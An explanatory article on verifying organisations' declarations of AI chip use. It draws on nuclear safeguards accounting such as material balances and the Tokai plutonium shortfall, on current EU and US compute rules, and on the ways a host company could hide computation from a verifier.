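# Verifying declared compute use: declarations, monitoring instruments and partial evidence

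## What a compute declaration says and what it means to verify one

Compute verification means checking what an organisation states about its use of AI chips. It exists mostly as proposals, which researchers began to publish in 2023 and which borrow heavily from nuclear inspection. An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies wire thousands of them into a cluster that can work on a single job. In training, a cluster builds or changes a model by running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. In inference, a cluster runs a finished model to answer questions or write code. Both are measured in operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Laws that single out the largest AI projects usually set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which some duty or limit applies.

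Suppose a company, the host, runs a cluster of 20,000 chips under an agreement that requires it to declare every quarter what the cluster did. For the last quarter, the host declared that all the chips trained one language model for 50 days at 40% of their top speed, served that model to customers for 25 days at 20%, and stood idle for the remaining 15 days while contractors repaired the cooling. An outside body, the verifier, has to decide whether to believe the host. It has the declaration, some of the host's records, perhaps readings from a few instruments, and a right to visit.

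The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives the usual reasons for tracking chips rather than something else. The most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, large clusters are hard to hide, and chips can be counted and withheld in a way that data and algorithms can't. One company, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that accounting for electricity, data or algorithms would be more intrusive than accounting for chips, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

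### The example cluster in numbers

If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 on 16-bit numbers, then 20,000 of them can do at most 2×10^19 a second. Over a 90-day quarter (7,776,000 seconds), the cluster can do at most about 1.56×10^26 operations.

No real job reaches the ceiling, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and machines break. The share of the ceiling that a workload uses is its utilisation, and 40% is a convenient figure to assume for a large training run.

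| Example cluster | At peak | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 1.56×10^26 | 6.2×10^25 |
| Time to reach 10^25 | 5.8 days | 14.5 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 | 58 days | 145 days |

The host's declaration is much lower than either total. The training run accounts for about 3.5×10^25 operations and the customer service for about 0.9×10^25, together 28% of the ceiling. The declaration does not account for the other 1.1×10^26 operations that the chips could in theory have done. Ordinary inefficiency may explain nearly all of this gap. But if the agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 operations, the line about the cooling repairs matters a great deal, because 15 days at 40% utilisation is enough for 1.04×10^25 operations.

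### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the host had to declare. In the example, the declaration is incorrect if the model trained for 60 days rather than 50. If all three lines are accurate but the company owns a second cluster in another country, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

To test whether a declaration is correct, the verifier looks for evidence that contradicts a specific statement in it. Testing whether the declaration is complete takes different work, because the verifier needs evidence that nothing was left out and the declaration doesn't show where to look for omissions.

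The host would have to hand over much more than three lines. Baker and colleagues divide the material into facts about ownership (which large clusters an organisation has) and facts about use. The declaration of use would include the model weights, the training data and the data from customers' use, the training code, and supporting details such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. Much of this is an AI company's most valuable property, so they propose that companies declare it through technology that runs a test on the material and releases only a small result, perhaps just a pass or a fail. Facts about ownership are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though such a list could be used to choose targets.

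Baker and colleagues' proposal covers only "large-scale" use, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The example cluster is well above that threshold. The limit exempts small companies and consumer hardware, and it also reflects a technical constraint. Verification methods tend to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so they cannot reliably detect small violations. As a result, a dangerous model running on a modest number of chips may go undetected, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous deployment need not be large.

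Monitoring is the gathering of readings, for instance from a power meter on a row of machines. It becomes verification only when someone compares the readings with a declaration to see whether they fit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that meters of this kind can show how much energy a chip draws and how it communicates, but not what it is computing.

Enforcement comes after verification and includes sanctions, export controls and any other response to a violation. In the nuclear case, a different body handles enforcement, and the inspectors mainly refer apparent violations to states through the UN Security Council. Some proposed hardware would combine verification and enforcement, because a chip that blocks a forbidden job does both. Since whoever controls the blocking mechanism controls the chips, Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such action.

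### Four things to establish

Baker and colleagues break the task into four subgoals, each of which is a claim to verify. They adapted a framework from the international nuclear inspectorate so that, if all four claims hold, the host cannot have used large-scale compute in breach of the rules. Applied to the example, the four claims are as follows.

- **The declared work ran as claimed.** The 50-day run really did produce this model, from this data and this code. The same question applies to the 25 days of inference, and to any non-AI work on the chips.
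- **The declared work has the properties that the rules require.** An honest host can still break a rule. It might truthfully declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences, or openly deploy a model without a required approval and hope that nobody notices.
- **The known clusters have no undeclared large-scale uses.** The chips really were idle during the cooling repairs, and no second job ran beside the declared one.
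- **No undeclared large-scale clusters exist.** The host has no extra chips in another hall of the same data centre, no separate site, and no large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work.

The check that the work ran as claimed tests whether the declaration is correct. The checks for hidden uses and hidden clusters test whether it is complete. Hidden clusters are harder to check for, because the verifier has no upper bound on the computation at an undeclared site. At a known cluster, capacity limits how much the host could be hiding, to 1.1×10^26 operations in the example.

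The scheme also lets us judge a verification regime by its weakest part. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the verifier would catch a false training record 90% of the time, hidden use of declared chips 90% of the time, and a hidden site 20% of the time. A host that wants to cheat and cares only about the odds of getting caught will build the hidden site, so the regime as a whole will catch it about 20% of the time. Better checks on training records would not raise that figure. But a second cluster of this size is expensive, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a host might accept a higher chance of getting caught to avoid paying for it.

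A host could also split the violation. If it hides 6×10^24 operations in the idle time of its declared cluster and another 6×10^24 at a secret site, each part stays below the 10^25 threshold but the total exceeds it. The proposed remedy is a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall figure. This works in principle, but every instrument must then be able to detect a violation half as large.

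Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually meet all four subgoals in practice through six largely independent routes: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They also write that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical routes until research on them makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

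### How nuclear safeguards set their goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked declarations for decades, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines the terms it uses. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty agrees to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. The only purpose of these safeguards is to verify that none of the material goes into weapons.

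The process starts with the state's own reports. Plant operators measure the material they hold and record what comes in and goes out, and a national authority compiles the reports for the agency. The state also describes each facility's layout and containment, and the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. For a new plant, it starts providing this description as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors then compare the records with what is in the plant, partly by calculating a material balance, which checks whether the material that should be there is there.

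The agency cannot investigate every missing gram, so it sets the size of loss that matters, called a significant quantity. The glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of the same isotope for low-enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. The figures allow for losses during manufacture and, according to the glossary, should not be confused with critical masses.

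Timing gets the same treatment. The agency estimates how long a state that had prepared everything else would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
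| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

These times help to determine how quickly the agency has to detect a diversion, and so how often inspectors need to look. Under the agency's traditional criteria, the inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody removed a significant quantity over an accounting period, including gradually in small amounts. To meet the timeliness component, they must inspect often enough to conclude that nobody removed one abruptly. The agency can then attach a detection probability, so safeguards provide a stated chance, rather than a certainty, of detecting a stated loss within a stated time. One example in the glossary is an inspection of fresh fuel that counts the items and has a 50% chance of finding a gross defect.

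Inspectors also assume that a state may cheat, and the glossary lists ways of doing it. A state might borrow material from another plant for the duration of an inspection, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, falsify operating records, or make it hard for inspectors to get in. The equivalents for compute would include borrowed chips, empty server cases and edited job logs. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) individually assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI.

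The safeguards goals carry over only partly to compute. Suppose an agreement treats 10^25 operations as its significant quantity. The example cluster can perform that many in 14.5 days at 40% utilisation. If the host starts a secret run on the first day of the quarter, the run ends about eleven weeks before the quarterly declaration is due. There is also little conversion time afterwards, because a trained model is a file that is ready to copy and run. A quarterly declaration could therefore meet a quantity goal but badly miss a timeliness goal. To get warning before the run ends, a verifier needs either instruments that report every few days or notice before the run begins.

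The compute threshold is less stable than its nuclear counterpart. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, whereas the number of operations behind a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and chips are becoming faster and more plentiful. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime can keep a fixed amount of compute, or a fixed capability, out of reach indefinitely. They expect verification to provide oversight of the newest capabilities for long enough that others can prepare defences. A compute regime would have to revise its significant quantity repeatedly, and each revision would reopen the negotiation.

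### Who has to declare compute at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act ties a notification duty to an operation count. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission from when the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. The host in the example would have to notify, since its declared training run is three and a half times the threshold. But the duty applies to a model and does not oblige the company to report what else it used its chips for that quarter, so even a correct notification does not show whether the company has declared all its compute use.

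The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, developers had to report on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report the existence, location and total power of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The order covered sites as well as models, which is at least a start on completeness. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Even under the order, neither the example cluster nor its training run would have had to be reported. The cluster has a fifth of the speed that triggered a report, and it would need a utilisation above 64% to pass 10^26 operations in 90 days.

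A newer American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with customers who rent chips remotely. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the public can still comment on it. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

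The set amount is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip in the example cluster scores 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit comes to 750 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same estimate from TechCrunch for the H100. The whole example cluster is about 27 times the limit. Because the limit applies to capacity, a verifier could test it by counting chips and reading rental contracts. Checking the European threshold, which applies to an accumulated total, requires knowing what the chips did.

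The rule makes companies disclose quite a lot about shipments but hardly anything about computation. Suppliers that ship without a licence to US-based companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must report every month. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Suppliers must also keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't supply that information, the law firm Katten advises in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier will be presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt first. Nuclear inspection similarly treats a refusal to cooperate as evidence.

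One exception in the rule does depend on what the computing power is used for. Suppliers need no licence if it serves only a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. A supplier that relies on the exception files the customer's name, the total processing performance and the checks it carried out, according to Katten. To confirm that the chips ran only a recommender, the bureau would need to establish that the declared work ran as claimed and that no other work ran beside it, and it can't establish either from a customer's name and a capacity figure.

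Malaysia may go further. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This would pair ownership information with a physical measurement, but the report is second-hand and describes a plan.

There is no international regime for declaring compute. No treaty obliges states to declare their clusters or what they run on them, and no international body has the right to enter a data centre and check. In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed a possible first version as under discussion. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out chips would confirm the notice before granting access.

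## Accounting for nuclear material and for computation

Nuclear inspectors test a declaration largely by calculating how much material a plant should hold, measuring how much it does hold, and asking whether measurement error could explain the difference. Researchers have proposed the same method for chips, counting operations or chip-hours instead of kilograms.

### The material balance

A plant operator measures the nuclear material that enters and leaves a defined area of the plant. At intervals, usually once a year, it also measures everything inside. For the period between two of these stocktakings, the IAEA defines material unaccounted for, or MUF, as follows:

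MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The bracket gives the book inventory, the amount the plant should hold according to its records. Receipts include any material the plant produces, and shipments include waste and losses to radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg, sends out 7,900 kg and ends with 380 kg. The book inventory is 400 kg, so MUF is 20 kg. A negative MUF would mean the plant seemed to have gained plutonium.

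MUF should be exactly zero when the material comes in countable pieces, such as complete fuel assemblies. Any other result means a bookkeeping mistake or a missing piece. If the material moves through the plant as liquid or powder, MUF would be exactly zero only by coincidence, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement is slightly off. To interpret the 20 kg, an inspector needs to know how large a MUF these effects usually produce on their own. The usual measure is the standard deviation of MUF, written σ_MUF.

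If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add up:

σ_MUF² = σ_opening² + σ_receipts² + σ_shipments² + σ_closing²

Errors of 3 kg and 4 kg therefore combine to 5 kg rather than 7 kg, since they partly cancel on average. Errors within each term also partly cancel, but only if they are random, meaning that they change from one measurement to the next. Suppose the plant receives its 8,000 kg in 100 batches of 80 kg and measures each batch to within 1%, or 0.8 kg. If the errors are random, the error in the total is only about 8 kg. If one badly calibrated instrument causes all of them, they are all in the same direction and the total is off by 80 kg. Repeating the measurements on the same instrument does not reduce this systematic error.

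The inspector then has to choose how large a MUF should raise an alarm. If nothing is missing and the measurement errors are normally distributed, MUF exceeds 1.645 σ_MUF 5% of the time, so an alarm set at that level has a 5% false-alarm rate. But a real loss of 1.645 σ_MUF would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower MUF as to raise it. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 σ_MUF larger, or 3.29 σ_MUF in total. A false-alarm rate of 1%, which the agency's glossary gives as a typical choice, raises this total to 3.97 σ_MUF.

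### Eight tonnes a year

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. The agency expects such a plant to close its plutonium balance with an uncertainty of about 1%, a standard it set in the 1970s from operating experience. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, σ_MUF is then about 80 kg. The smallest loss that the balance would detect 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms, is about 263 kg, compared with a significant quantity of 8 kg.

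These figures are close to those of a real plant. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, discusses a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Assuming 1% uncertainty and one inventory a year, Miller put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

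A loss of 8 kg is almost undetectable in such a balance. With the threshold set at 132 kg, the alarm would have about a 6% chance of going off in a year when someone had taken 8 kg, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. Detecting the 8 kg loss reliably from the annual balance alone would require a σ_MUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

According to Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of plutonium reprocessing, the agency accepted that it could not meet the 8 kg goal at such plants and adopted a looser target based on what measurement could achieve. That target had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Some people saw the removal as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests that it may have served to hide how poorly conventional accounting performed.

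An operator can remove some plutonium, report the lower closing stock accurately, and rely on the loss passing for measurement error. The agency calls this "diversion into MUF", and it requires no false records. An operator that instead claims the missing plutonium is still in its containers risks an inspector measuring them. An operator can also reduce a suspiciously large MUF by writing material off as waste or decay. The glossary calls such write-offs "MUF tuners" if they are unverified.

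An operator with bad instruments has a large uncertainty in its material balance (σ_MUF), and so more room to hide a loss. Inspectors therefore measure a sample of the material themselves and compare the operator's claimed uncertainty with international standards. Cameras and seals provide evidence that does not depend on the balance.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had accumulated a 206 kg shortfall of plutonium since opening in 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The government had already reported the shortfall to the International Atomic Energy Agency and denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly.

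The number was a shipper/receiver difference, which is closely related to MUF. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains before shipping it, and the reprocessing plant measures the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. Over 25 years, the calculated total had exceeded the measured total by 206 kg, about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes that the plant had extracted.

UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples from the plant's tanks of highly radioactive liquid waste. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

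In April the science ministry cut the shortfall to 59 kg. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error. The ministry's own paper, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), gives a fuller account:

| Where the 206 kg went | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Into liquid-waste tanks with sludge from the filters, bypassing the tank where the plant measured its input | 106 kg |
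| Radioactive decay before measurement, which the accounts had left out until 1994 | 29 kg |
| Stuck to discarded pieces of fuel cladding | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The plant arrived at the 12 kg with a neutron detector that it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory. For the largest item, it found 94 kg in the waste tanks, added 17 kg that had already gone on to a plant that seals waste in glass, and took off 4 kg that had entered the tanks after the input measurement. (The figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

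The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors, and it reported that the agency had confirmed the corrected figures. Lyman could not see how Japan had derived such precise numbers, since plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure and the composition of the original fuel was also uncertain.

The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, so the corrected accounts alone could not rule out a diversion. According to MEXT, the agency's judgement also drew on inspections, surveillance and checks of the plant's design. The ministry acknowledged that the correction had taken too long.

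### Closing the books more often

A plant can reduce the uncertainty in each material balance by calculating balances more often, since less material passes through in each period. In near-real-time accounting, the operator continually updates detailed records of its stock and every change to it, including the measurement uncertainties, and makes them available to inspectors. The operator does not have to empty the plant for each balance. Where it cannot measure the material inside a piece of equipment, it estimates the amount and states the uncertainty.

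A monthly balance for the 8-tonne plant covers about 667 kg. One per cent of that is 6.7 kg, so the reliably detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. The real figure would be higher, because every monthly balance also includes errors in estimating what is in the pipes and tanks. But someone who removed 50 kg at once would probably set off an alarm within weeks, instead of going unnoticed in an annual balance.

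Theft is harder to detect when it is spread over time. Taking 8 kg over a year means taking 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly σ_MUF. The verifier can add up the twelve monthly MUFs to look for gradual theft, but if the 1% error is systematic, it accumulates too, and σ_MUF for the year is again 80 kg.

Frequent accounts also help only if someone acts on them. In 2001, British Nuclear Fuels and European inspectors described near-real-time accounting as fully operational at the Thorp reprocessing plant in England. A pipe feeding one of the plant's measuring tanks later broke and leaked 83.4 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports that nobody noticed for eight months, until the plant's safeguards staff saw an unusual shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. Confirming the leak took another month. The company's review then stated that the accounting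 system was not designed to track material in close to real time.

### The balance for chips

The chip version of this is compute accounting. Baker and colleagues describe it as comparing the computing capacity that a host had with the amount that its declared work can explain. A simple form of the balance is:

unexplained capacity = (chips × peak rate × time) − (declared operations ÷ utilisation)

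The division by utilisation converts work done into capacity taken up. A job that runs at 40% of peak speed still occupies the chips completely, so its operations have to count for two and a half times their number. Here is the balance for the example cluster:

| | Days of the whole cluster | Capacity in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Available in the quarter | 90 | 1.56×10^26 |
| Training: 3.46×10^25 operations ÷ 0.4 | 50 | 8.64×10^25 |
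| Customer service: 0.86×10^25 operations ÷ 0.2 | 25 | 4.32×10^25 |
| Left over | 15 | 2.59×10^25 |

The leftover 15 days are when the cooling was being repaired. A verifier with trustworthy electricity meters could check whether the chips were active then and, if they were idle, subtract those days from the available capacity, which would bring the balance to zero. Baker and colleagues think many methods could count active chip-hours, because the count can be quite coarse and data centres already bill their customers by the chip-hour. They suggest placing meters at each server's power supply and protecting them with cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

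Every other entry needs a check too. The verifier can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, or rerun parts of the work and count the operations with software or hardware counters. The peak rate depends on the chip and the number format. An H100, for example, can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the declaration has to state the format. The verifier might not trust the manufacturer's stated rate if the manufacturer and the host are in the same country. It could instead test the chip against a reference chip, or strip one down and scan it layer by layer.

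The remaining quantity, utilisation, is much harder to determine. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. They say a core problem for this kind of accounting is that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation, even with external measurements.

### What ten percentage points can hide

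Suppose the verifier can estimate the cluster's average utilisation over the quarter only to within 10 percentage points. Ten per cent of the quarter's capacity is about 1.6×10^25 operations, so the uncertainty could hide undeclared work amounting to more than one and a half times the EU's 10^25 threshold. To bring that amount below the threshold, the verifier would have to know utilisation to within about 6.4 points.

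The host can use this uncertainty by working more efficiently than it admits. Suppose it really achieved 50% utilisation in training and 30% in customer service:

| Declared work | Time declared | Time really needed | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 days at 40% | 40 days at 50% | 10 days |
| Customer service | 25 days at 20% | 16.7 days at 30% | 8.3 days |

The host has gained 18.3 days on the whole cluster. If it uses them for a secret training run at 50% utilisation, the run performs about 1.6×10^25 operations. The declaration is false only about how long the declared work took. The chips did stand idle during the repairs, and every operation it lists was performed.

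A ten-point understatement is quite plausible, since Baker and colleagues note that developers already commonly reach about 50% utilisation in training. They therefore suggest that the verifier assume the host is efficient and use a high estimate of utilisation when calculating how much time the declared work would take. At 50% and 30% utilisation, the declared work would take only 56.7 of the 75 working days, and the host would have to account for the other 18.3.

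But an honest host with mediocre engineers would fail the same test, because it would have needed all 75 days and still could not account for 18.3 of them. Baker and colleagues propose basing the estimate on the efficiency achievable in practice rather than on a large overestimate. The verifier could also help the host reach that efficiency, and perhaps pay for the improvement. This would mean giving away technology, which a rival state may not want to do, although Baker and colleagues expect the possible gains to be limited.

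The nuclear formula gives a stricter standard. If the errors in utilisation were random and followed a bell curve, a 95% chance of catching 10^25 hidden operations with a 5% false-alarm rate would require a standard deviation of no more than about 3×10^24 operations, or two percentage points of utilisation. The plutonium plant would need a much tighter 0.03%, because 8 kg is only 0.1% of its yearly plutonium, whereas 10^25 operations are 6.4% of the example cluster's quarterly capacity. A cluster ten times as large would need a precision of 0.2 percentage points.

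The main difficulty is that the host knows how efficient its software is and the verifier doesn't. The resulting error can push every day's balance in the same direction, like a badly calibrated scale, and the host can choose the direction. Ordinary fluctuations would be a smaller problem. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by only 1–2% with the time of day.

More frequent balances have the same limitation here as at the reprocessing plant. With daily accounts, the verifier could quickly notice if the whole cluster switched to an undeclared job. But if the host diverts 10 percentage points of capacity each day, no single day looks unusual, and the hidden work passes 10^25 operations after 58 days.

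Baker and colleagues also describe two variants of the balance that don't start from an assumed utilisation. The verifier could estimate the operations that the chips performed from physical measurements, chiefly of power, although the conversion from power to operations is uncertain. Or it could count the chip-hours whose pattern of power use or data traffic fits the declared work. The second method is a useful complement to the utilisation estimate because a host that had found a faster way to run its software might be exposed by an unexpected pattern. But the host might be able to compress a job into fewer hours while keeping the expected pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether this attack would work.

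### Repeated operations and wasted time

An accurate count of the operations on the chips would still not be enough to balance the accounts, because chips often do the same calculation twice. In training, a forward pass runs a batch of data through the model, and a backward pass then goes back through the same steps to calculate how the weights should change. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Engineers therefore distinguish model operations, which count each necessary step once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats.

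Recomputation can create a large gap between model operations and hardware operations. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so a host that recomputes the entire forward pass does four units of work instead of three. A declared run of 3.46×10^25 model operations then requires 4.61×10^25 hardware operations. A host that claims full recomputation but keeps the intermediate results can present 1.15×10^25 hidden operations as repeats, which is more than the EU threshold.

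Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap, a ratio of one, would rule out recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. Inference doesn't normally involve recomputation, so its ratio is already one and the cap wouldn't make it less efficient.

A host can also inflate its declared work in cruder ways. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declaration for near-duplicates and insisting that they be rare, since a sensible operator would store a result rather than recompute it. Or the host might submit code full of pointless calculations that its chips never carried out. The verifier could examine the code for padding and check whether the model is as good as its claimed training should have made it, but Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest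 of these tricks to counter. In inference, the host could claim to have run a large model when it had predicted that model's answers using less compute. To prevent this, the verifier could require the intermediate results to be reproducible as well as the answers.

A host can also hide computation by misreporting which machine ran each job. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. In a given time, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while the other can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The host claims that it ran each job on the slower server for that job and completed 100 operations of each. It actually ran each job on the faster server, finished in half the time and used the remaining time to do another 200 operations in secret. To prevent this, the verifier should accept only roughly efficient assignments, which an honest host would normally prefer.

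Failed runs complicate the accounts further. When a machine breaks down during training, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats everything since. Developers also abandon some experiments without producing a model that anyone uses. Both use chip-hours, so a fair balance has to allow for them. But a host that can write off time as failures or repairs without evidence has the equivalent of a MUF tuner. The host would need to keep the saved copies and failure logs for the verifier to check, though many developers would otherwise have little reason to keep them.

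AI chips may also be used for other work, such as simulating weather or testing molecules for use as drugs. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host could move such work to other kinds of chips, or do the same task with a neural network so that the AI checks apply. If the work stays on the AI chips, the verifier could check saved stages of a simulation or try to classify the job from its code and how it moves data. If the work isn't sensitive, the host could let the verifier inspect it.

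### A stock and a flow

An inspector who doubts last year's figure for a stock of plutonium can measure the material again, because it stays where it is until someone moves it or it decays. Computation is a flow of operations, each of which happens once and leaves behind some heat and perhaps a changed number in memory.

The largest part of the Tokai correction depended on this. The 106 kg had slipped past the measuring tank over many years, but much of it was still in the waste tanks when analysts looked for it. A neighbouring fuel plant had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Lyman recounts that by 1994 its unexplained balance had grown to about 69 kg, which the operator attributed to powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium. Measurements from outside the boxes were uncertain by about 15%, too much to exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted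 the boxes cut open, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million to remove and clean out the old boxes and install new ones. By November 1996, it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

Nobody can measure chip-hours after they have been used, however much money they spend. If the meters failed for a week in July, that week's chip-hours cannot be measured in December.

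In a nuclear balance, the closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If the operator overstates its midyear stock by 5 kg, the first half of the year shows a false gain of 5 kg and the second half a false loss of 5 kg, which cancel in the annual total. The compute balance has no opening or closing stock, because a host cannot save unused chip-hours for later. A mistake in one quarter therefore stays in the annual total, and later measurements cannot correct it.

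Compute does have a physical stock, the chips. They can be counted individually, so the strict rule for fuel assemblies applies to them. If 20,000 chips become 19,800, the host has to explain where the other 200 went. An inspector can repeat the count next year. The count gives the cluster's capacity but doesn't show what the chips were used for.

Some traces of the work also last. Training produces a model, and the host can save intermediate copies of it, along with the data and code. If the host keeps these records, a verifier can later test the declared jobs by re-running a sample. Idle time leaves nothing to re-run, so for the 15 days of cooling repairs the verifier has to depend on evidence from that period, such as meter readings, camera footage or the contractors' memories.

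Chips could in principle keep a lasting count of their own work, much as an odometer records how far a car has driven. Baker and colleagues describe chips that issue a signed certificate for each job and store the number of certificates in memory that can only count upwards, for instance by burning tiny fuses. If each certificate also recorded the chip-hours used, the host could account for all its chip time only by handing over every certificate. This would remove much of the recounting problem, but only if the host couldn't tamper with the chips, and current chips do not offer that assurance against a determined state.

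### The case for keeping accounts anyway

The best argument for compute accounting is that the verifier only has to confirm the permitted work and show that too little time remains for anything else, without having to recognise the forbidden work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this approach for a ban on training runs above a certain size. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks the register, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs. The data centre then demonstrates that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. A host could disguise a secret run as almost any other kind of job, but the chip-hours it used would still count towards the total.

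Accounting also makes other kinds of cheating harder. A host may need a lot of computation to forge a convincing record of a training run. Baker and colleagues point out that if the verifier has matched nearly all the chip-hours to genuine work, the host has little computation left for forgery. The accounting in turn relies on the declared jobs being genuine, so accounting and checks on individual jobs support each other.

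The argument weakens when too many hours rest on indirect evidence. Scher and Thiergart call the claim that too few unverified hours remain "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying chip activity from the outside. Re-running jobs would give firmer evidence, but it requires a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they consider hard to achieve. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal version of their report, is positive about logging and checking workloads but warns that indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat, especially as algorithms and distributed training methods improve.

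Limiting what some of the chips can do would make the accounting easier. Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection is fast enough to carry text to and from a running model, but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Unexplained hours on such chips would matter much less for a ban on large training runs, so the verifier could concentrate on the other chips. They think existing technology would need only minor changes, although inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

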